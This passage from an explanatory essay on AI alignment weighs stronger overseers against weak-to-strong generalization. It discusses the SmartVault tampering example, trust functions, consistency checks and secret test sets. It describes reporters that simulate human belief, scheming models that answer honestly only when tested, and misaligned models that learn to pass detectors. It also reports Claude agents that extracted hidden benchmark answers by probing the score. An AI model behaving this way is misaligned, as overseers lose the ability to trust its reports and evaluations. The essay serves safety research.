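V × (m − 1) / n

where V is an upper limit on the average squared size of a label. With ten supervisors and 900 labels, that is 1% of V. The bound doesn't depend on how complex the student's representation is, so a larger student doesn't need more labels for this choice.

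The same theory helps decide whether to buy many weak labels or a few good ones. Weak supervisors reduce how much the student has to learn from correct labels, but even their best blend leaves some error. Suppose learning from correct labels alone means estimating about 1,000 quantities, choosing among ten supervisors means estimating nine, the label noise has a variance of 1, and the best blend leaves an extra error of 0.1. In Li and Cai's simplified setting, it is better to use the correct labels to choose among the weak supervisors until there are roughly (1,000 − 9)/0.1, or about 9,900, correct labels. Beyond that, it is better to learn from the correct labels alone.

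These results hold for squared error and for linear learners, such as a final layer trained on top of a fixed network. Fine-tuning a whole language model is generally not linear in this sense, and Li and Cai tested the theory only on synthetic data. They don't establish how often a supervisor's accuracy poorly predicts its value in practice.

The labels also have to cover the cases that matter. If tampering occurs in one plan out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 labels has a 90% chance of containing no example of it. Comparing overseers doesn't fill this gap, because it can reveal only the errors they don't share. If every available overseer believes the tampered vault is safe, their answers contain no sign of a problem, and someone outside the group has to supply a correct label.

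### Learning which weak labels to believe

Developers can choose among one overseer's labels instead of choosing among overseers. The method in *Trust Functions* starts with questions that have known answers. A weak model answers them, and a small network learns to predict from the weak model's internal activations whether each answer is right. The network then scores the weak model's answers to new questions, and a stronger student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

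In one test, the weak model had 1 billion parameters and got 43.1% of multiple-choice questions right. The student had 13 billion parameters and started at 73.8%. Training on randomly chosen weak labels raised it only to 74.7%, while training on the filtered weak labels raised it to 80.9%, close to the 81.2% it reached with correct labels. The trust function had been trained on a different set of multiple-choice questions, so it didn't need correct answers for the new ones.

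The method also worked with a very weak teacher. A model that solved under 5% of problems from a mathematics competition supplied labels for one that solved 18.9%. After training on the filtered labels, the student solved 26.6%, compared with 27.4% after training with correct answers. The filter contributed less here, since the student reached 26.0% when trained on unfiltered labels.

Filtering removes the predictable errors that push training toward a simulator of the overseer. But a perfect filter leaves only questions that the weak overseer answered correctly, and on those the human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers. So trust functions can protect a model's existing preference for truth but can't create one.

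A filter trained where answers are known may also fail in an unfamiliar field, where developers need it most. Trust functions carried over well between sets of multiple-choice questions but got worse when the form of the task changed, for instance to chess puzzles. And if the overseer is a person, nobody can read their activations, so the filter would need some other sign that they are about to make a mistake.

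### Describing a better overseer

In evaluation-conditioned training, Harris and colleagues keep the weak labels but describe the evaluator in every training prompt, then ask the model to satisfy a better evaluator. The descriptions caused the improvements reported earlier for this method. When Harris and colleagues shuffled them so that they no longer matched the training data, the model accepted wrong sums 47.6% of the time, about the same as with no descriptions. With correct descriptions, the model accepted more wrong sums when the prompt described a more suggestible evaluator, so it had learned how the reward depended on the evaluator.

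It is less clear how far the model had to extrapolate. When a user's sum was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing, where s measured how suggestible the evaluator was. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. When s was below 1, telling the truth earned more than agreeing. The model had therefore seen some evaluators reward the right answer more on the same questions where others rewarded the wrong one more, and the test at zero suggestibility went further in the same direction. In the SmartVault, the equivalent would be having some overseers who can already detect the tampering.

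The political experiment is closer to real extrapolation because none of the evaluators in the training data was unbiased. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training answers and a related model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the results, so Harris and colleagues treat the size of the improvement as only a rough indication.

In the vault example, developers might label some plans after watching the video, some after a debate and some after a week of expert inspection, and describe the method each time. They would then ask the model what an evaluator who had examined every transistor would conclude. A direct translator would use the predictor's information and report the theft. A human simulator could instead predict what engineers *expect* such an examination to find. Since no engineer knows about the quirk that corrupts the camera's memory, it would answer that the diamond is safe. Both interpretations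 of the description fit every label from the weaker evaluators, so those labels don't determine which one the model will apply to a stronger evaluator.

Evaluation-conditioned training still makes better use of mixed labels than treating them all as equally reliable. An experiment could also show which reading a model adopts. Researchers would keep one group of well-informed overseers out of training, choose questions that all the weaker groups get wrong in the same way, and ask the model to answer as the missing group would. If it answered correctly, it would have used its own knowledge to infer what a better overseer would see.

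## How to divide research effort between overseers and generalization

A laboratory with twenty alignment researchers has to decide how many should build better overseers and how many should study what models learn from existing labels. Arguments about this often conflate three claims: that developers need stronger overseers, that stronger overseers would be enough, and that the next researcher should work on them.

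### Necessary, sufficient or the best next step

Labels from unaided people fit the human simulator as well as the direct translator, but this ambiguity alone doesn't establish that developers need stronger overseers. Stronger overseers are necessary only if nothing else favours the translator and the model will face cases where the two reporters disagree in ways that matter. If pretraining already inclines models towards truthful answers, that would favour the translator. Transfer from machine-checked proofs might also favour it, as might a regularizer that survives ARC's counterexamples. A model that only summarizes documents its users could read themselves may never face a disagreement that matters.

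Stronger overseers are enough only if other premises hold. The overseer has to be right on nearly every question that matters, because training may produce a simulator of that overseer. Training has to find the behaviour that the labels reward, and the model has to behave the same way when it knows nobody can check. ARC assumed that debate and amplification worked and still said they would not be enough. These methods don't yet work as well as ARC assumed. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on UK AISI's alignment agenda, Pfau calls existing methods inadequate for scalable oversight even if no model is deceptive.

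Someone could reject both claims and still assign the next researcher to oversight. That choice depends on how the two lines of work combine. Suppose, for illustration, that work on overseers has a 30% chance of succeeding and work on generalization has a 60% chance. Suppose also that the two chances are independent, and that adding a team to either line of work would raise its chance by ten percentage points.

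| | Chance of success now | Extra team on overseers | Extra team on generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 72% | 76% | 79% |
| Both are needed | 18% | 24% | 21% |

The extra team should join the more promising line of research if either better overseers or better generalization would be enough alone, and the weaker line if both are needed. Leike thought either would be enough if it worked perfectly. Bad news about oversight therefore doesn't settle where the team should go. Leike reported in *Alignment is not solved* that much of a year's work on hard fuzzy tasks had produced little progress, which could mean that more effort would also be wasted or that oversight is the bottleneck.

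### One research programme

Radhakrishnan would not divide researchers between the two approaches, because a single method can use both. Stronger overseers improve the labels, and work on generalization improves what a model learns from a given set of labels. In one of Radhakrishnan's examples, a person asks the model to criticize two replies, then picks one and states how confident they are. A reward model trains only on the confident choices. The critiques strengthen the overseer, and the selection of labels is meant to improve generalization. Even a team that uses only one approach should compare its results with the best method from the other.

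In 2023 there was a practical reason to keep the approaches separate. Only the best models could follow instructions well enough to take part in a debate, so oversight experiments had to use overseers and models of similar ability. Generalization experiments are most interesting when the gap in ability is large, but a GPT-2-level supervisor can't judge a debate. This obstacle has since become smaller. In the 2026 debate experiments, one judge that could solve only an eighth of the puzzles still benefited from hearing a critic.

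Radhakrishnan proposes judging both approaches by the same tests. If developers assume that the model isn't scheming (trying to deceive them), they can run a sandwiching experiment, in which a team may use any combination of methods in a field where the correct answers are hidden from it. If the model may be scheming, they use the adversarial test, in which one team tries to sabotage another team's method. That test assumes developers have learned little about how training generalizes, and weak-to-strong research is meant to improve that understanding. How developers rank the methods will depend partly on how likely they think scheming is.

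Some recent work belongs to both lines of research, such as *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), which describes its method as both scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization. A weak model criticizes a stronger model's answers instead of labelling or judging them. The critiques improved the stronger model's performance both when it used them directly and when it trained with them.

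Researchers disagree on whether weak-to-strong generalization is a form of scalable oversight. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) lists it as a scalable oversight protocol, alongside debate. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) contrasts the two, because scalable oversight improves human supervision, whereas weak-to-strong generalization makes the best use of unreliable supervision.

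People also disagree about whether weak-to-strong generalization is a technique at all. In the original experiments, a small model stood in for a person, so the set-up can be seen as a simulation of the oversight problem, and the techniques as the specific methods tested in it, such as the confidence loss. On this reading, asking whether to fund oversight or weak-to-strong generalization means comparing a technique with a set-up for testing techniques. A proposal to combine debate with weak-to-strong generalization may then add only the hope that the model will generalize well from imperfect verdicts, unless it includes a specific change to training, such as a particular loss or a rule for selecting labels.

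### Leike's combinations and the arithmetic of compute

*Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* gives eight examples of how the two could work together. Several apply them in sequence. In one, people compare replies with AI help, and the most powerful model then learns a reward model from these comparisons by the best available weak-to-strong method. In another, people judge a sample of debates, and the model extends their judgements to new ones. With task decomposition, generalization is used when a task can't be split any further.

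Another option is to divide the questions, using oversight wherever people can supervise and generalization wherever checking is no easier than doing the work or labels are very scarce. Developers could also use each approach to check the other. They might train a model with oversight and evaluate it with a reward model that generalizes from human labels, or train it with that reward model and have people use AI help to look for problems.

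When Leike wrote the post, nobody on the team had studied how reliable such a reward model remains when another model optimizes against it. The SmartVault's search through action sequences would do exactly that. Cross-checking also works only if the two approaches fail on different questions. If a reward model has learned what people believe, it will approve the tampered footage, just as an unaided viewer would.

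Leike considered models with up to 10,000 times the effective compute of a human-level one, a gap of four orders of magnitude that he thought might correspond to two or three rounds of recursive reward modelling. He estimated that simple weak-to-strong training and the ease of checking work cover two or three of those orders, which leaves one or two for oversight and other techniques.

The estimate doesn't favour oversight, since an extra order of magnitude from generalization would help just as much. It is also sensitive to its assumptions. If simple weak-to-strong training contributes nothing on questions where people are confidently wrong, the remainder grows to between two and three orders of magnitude. Debate and critiques depend on checking being easier than producing, so listing that advantage separately may count it twice. Leike pointed out that models' skills are very uneven. A model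 that beat human alignment researchers at every relevant task would probably be far ahead of them at many, and so might lie beyond the target.

Superintelligence is much further away on this scale, more than ten orders of magnitude above human level. With the same contributions from generalization and easier checking, at least seven would remain. Leike plans to leave those to an automated researcher, a model that can do alignment research better than people. Under this plan, overseers only have to work until developers can trust that researcher. This is a smaller job than keeping up with AI forever, but it still covers models people can't fully check.

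### Many checks against one consistent picture

Leike's post also suggests catching lies by testing whether a model's claims are consistent. The model's answer to a whole task should match its answers to the separate parts. Its answers should stay the same when someone rewords the question, especially if it can't remember the first version. They should also obey logic and probability, fit the model's own critiques and explanations, agree with copies of the model trained on human labels, and match what researchers can see inside the network. A model that passes all these checks either tells the truth or is "an incredibly consistent liar". Each added check means a model must be more capable to lie undetected, so enough checks should put this beyond the best existing models.

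If a liar has a 50% chance of passing each of ten independent checks, it will pass all ten about once in 1,000 attempts.

The human simulator has a much easier time than this liar because it doesn't have to invent and remember a story. In the tampered vault, it answers every question from the viewer's picture of events, in which the camera works and the diamond is on its pedestal. If asked, it says that the camera's memory is intact and that nobody has left with a bag. These answers fit together, and rewording the questions doesn't change them. A copy trained on human labels might be another human simulator and give the same answers. The ten checks are then hardly better than one, because the simulator passes them all for the same reason. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* notes that if someone tampers with sensors to show a convincing fiction, the readings are coherent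 because the fiction was designed to look coherent.

Some checks would be harder for the simulator to pass. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent, so a faithful simulator would reproduce their inconsistencies, including the odd correlation between tampering and safety that ARC considered penalizing. Developers could also compare the reporter's answers with the predictor's forecasts of later events. An answer that the diamond is safe contradicts a forecast that a jeweller who opens the vault next week will find an empty pedestal. To defeat this check, a thief would have to fool the jeweller and everyone who looks afterwards. ARC's worst case allows for a deception that lasts forever, but many real deceptions would end sooner.

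Someone still has to think to ask about the jeweller. *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, UK AISI's list of research problems it would like to fund, says that in general the model itself must discover which questions bear on a given answer. Nobody knows whether consistency across a fixed number of questions guarantees consistency overall.

### Overseers as examiners

Even if truth is the more salient concept and easily collected labels are enough for training, developers will want evidence that the training worked before they rely on the result. Human simulators and direct translators give the same answers to questions people can check, and nobody has correct answers to the other questions to compare theirs with. Canavan and colleagues therefore warn that an unsupervised method's failure may go unnoticed until it is catastrophic. Their example is a method for detecting AI systems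 that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method has learned the wrong concept, it reports that everything is fine, as it would if no system had broken the law.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a similar reason for taking validation seriously. *An Alien Mind* calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment, and Pachocki doubts that anyone will soon have a satisfactory theory of it without help from more powerful AI. For now, Pachocki considers the ability to test alignment techniques "arguably even more important" than the techniques themselves. On this argument, strong overseers would be necessary for testing even if nobody trained on their labels.

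An exam needs far fewer labels than training does. Christiano's figure of 9,000 bits was a guess at how strongly *training* favors the simulator. Developers don't know which reporter training favors, so before the test they might consider the two equally likely. If the model then truthfully answers ten cases where the two reporters disagree, the odds against a simulator of unaided people become about 10²⁰ to 1. This uses the earlier probabilities of 0.99 for a reporter's own answer and 0.01 for the other. Measuring how often the model fails takes more cases, but if it gets 300 out of 300 right, developers can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such cases is below about 1%.

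Under the same assumptions, training needed about 1,360 strong labels, and about 10,000 more if developers also used a million weak labels with 1% predictable errors. If each strong label cost $10,000 in expert time (an invented figure), the 300 test labels would cost $3 million and the 10,000 extra training labels $100 million. Leike also mentions checking rare cases with "extremely expensive evaluation procedures", which a laboratory could afford for a test but not for a whole training set.

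This requires fewer labels, but the overseer has to be just as good. A model that simulates the overseer gets full marks because it gives the overseer's answers, even where they are wrong. So the test can't reveal tampering that the overseer can't recognize, and the overseer has to improve as models do. A scheming model might also recognize the test and answer honestly only during it.

Developers can learn the correct answers to some test questions without a strong overseer, by staging an attack or by waiting until an experiment has run to see whether the model's advice was right. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted in November 2025 from an internal Anthropic document, recommends model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a known flaw. It predicts that the best evidence for a future training method will come from trying it on such models beforehand.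 This makes strong overseers less essential for testing, provided that the planted flaws resemble the ones that arise naturally.

### Keeping the exam secret

Once developers have reliable labels for disagreement cases, they have to choose between training on them and saving them for testing. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example where 90% of training ideas produce a misaligned model, one that doesn't pursue the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A developer who trains models until one passes therefore has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. If the developer instead adds the test to the training objective, the chance probably stays at about 10%, because misaligned models learn to pass it.

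The first developer has to train between five and six models on average, which may be too expensive for the largest models. The 50% figure also depends on the assumed numbers. If only 1% of ideas worked and aligned models were only twice as likely to pass, the chance would be about 2%.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that neither rule always holds, since what matters is the product of two quantities:

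Odds that a passing model is aligned = odds before the test × (chance that an aligned model passes / chance that a misaligned one passes)

Training on the test can be worthwhile even if it makes the test less useful, as long as it raises the share of aligned models enough. If it raised that share from 10% to 60% and made the test useless, the developer would have a 60% chance of ending up with an aligned model, compared with 50% from holding the test back. The post itself recommends using good tests on throwaway runs to learn which training ideas to abandon.

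Trying one idea after another also helps less if they all fail for the same reason, which could easily happen here. If human belief is the more salient concept, every method that relies on easily obtained labels may produce a human simulator. The test would still be useful, because a long run of failures would give developers a good reason to stop relying on such methods.

Tests also lose value with repeated use. Some of the Claude agents that Wen and colleagues assigned to weak-to-strong training worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Others tried many random seeds and kept the best. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. The five-day run in which nine agents recovered nearly the whole gap cost roughly $18,000 in compute and model use. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck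 in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. If trying a new generalization method is that cheap, the next researcher may be most useful writing disagreement cases that the agents have never seen.

### Which investment gains where

The best use of extra effort depends mainly on whether truth is more salient than human belief and on how far the overseer is behind the model.

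| | Overseer slightly behind | Overseer far behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Truth more salient** | Neither gains much, since cheap labels mostly work | Generalization, with strong overseers for a small test set |
| **Human belief more salient** | Stronger overseers, since a simulator of an aided person is seldom wrong | Information other than labels, while stronger overseers buy time |

Nobody knows which row is right, and an experiment that settled this would improve every later funding decision. The column that applies changes as models improve. In November 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* still placed current models among those that people can understand by reading what they do. A year later, AI systems had produced major proofs that hardly anyone understood, though in that field a program could check them. A system that searches for whatever its overseer will approve also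 belongs in the right-hand column sooner than its general ability suggests, because it looks for the overseer's few mistakes.

### What laboratories and public bodies are paying for

Google DeepMind leaned toward oversight in 2025, when it named amplified oversight as its way of training systems to pursue the right goals (Google DeepMind, 2025). Amplified oversight is its term for being able to tell whether an AI system's answers are good or bad. Its safety team still describes the approach paper from that year as the best statement of its overall vision, but the team now focuses "more on landing things in production", according to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026).

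Pachocki, of OpenAI, describes two methods of alignment training in use. In one, a judge, usually an AI, scores the model's actions against written principles, so the results depend on how many situations the judge covers. The other builds on good behaviour the model picked up in pretraining, which can break down when developers later train the model hard on difficult goals. These weaknesses roughly match those each side of the oversight debate sees in the other. For validation, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but the company's evaluations indicate that this monitoring is becoming less reliable.

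The essay adapted from Anthropic's internal document calls for research on both overseers and generalization, and for oversight that can scale without people supplying correct answers. Anthropic has also continued to automate alignment research. Its *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026) describes Claude training models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception, and calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

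Public money has gone to a wider range of topics. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants from its Alignment Project, chosen from more than 800 applications. Total funding was £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. One grant supports work by LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, on a system that tracks where information comes from to separate fact from opinion, a distinction close to the one between truth and human belief. Another supports work at Stanford that aims to make it easier to predict which solution training will find. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* calls for the kind of tests the validation argument requires, including debate questions on which a dishonest system could succeed with obfuscated arguments. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the institute is unlikely to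 run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

Many of the alignment questions listed by UK AISI's Alignment Project concern scalable oversight and debate. UK AISI says this largely reflects what its own teams and collaborators have worked on, not how important those topics are. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is several times the Alignment Project's funding, and Resolution intends to study both the training signal and what models learn from it.

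Headcounts don't show how the field divides its effort between overseers and generalization, so they can't establish that either is short of researchers. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 2 to 20 full-time researchers work on weak-to-strong generalization, but the papers it lists under that heading include one on scaling laws for scalable oversight and one on debate. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) puts scalable oversight in a miscellaneous category with several other topics.
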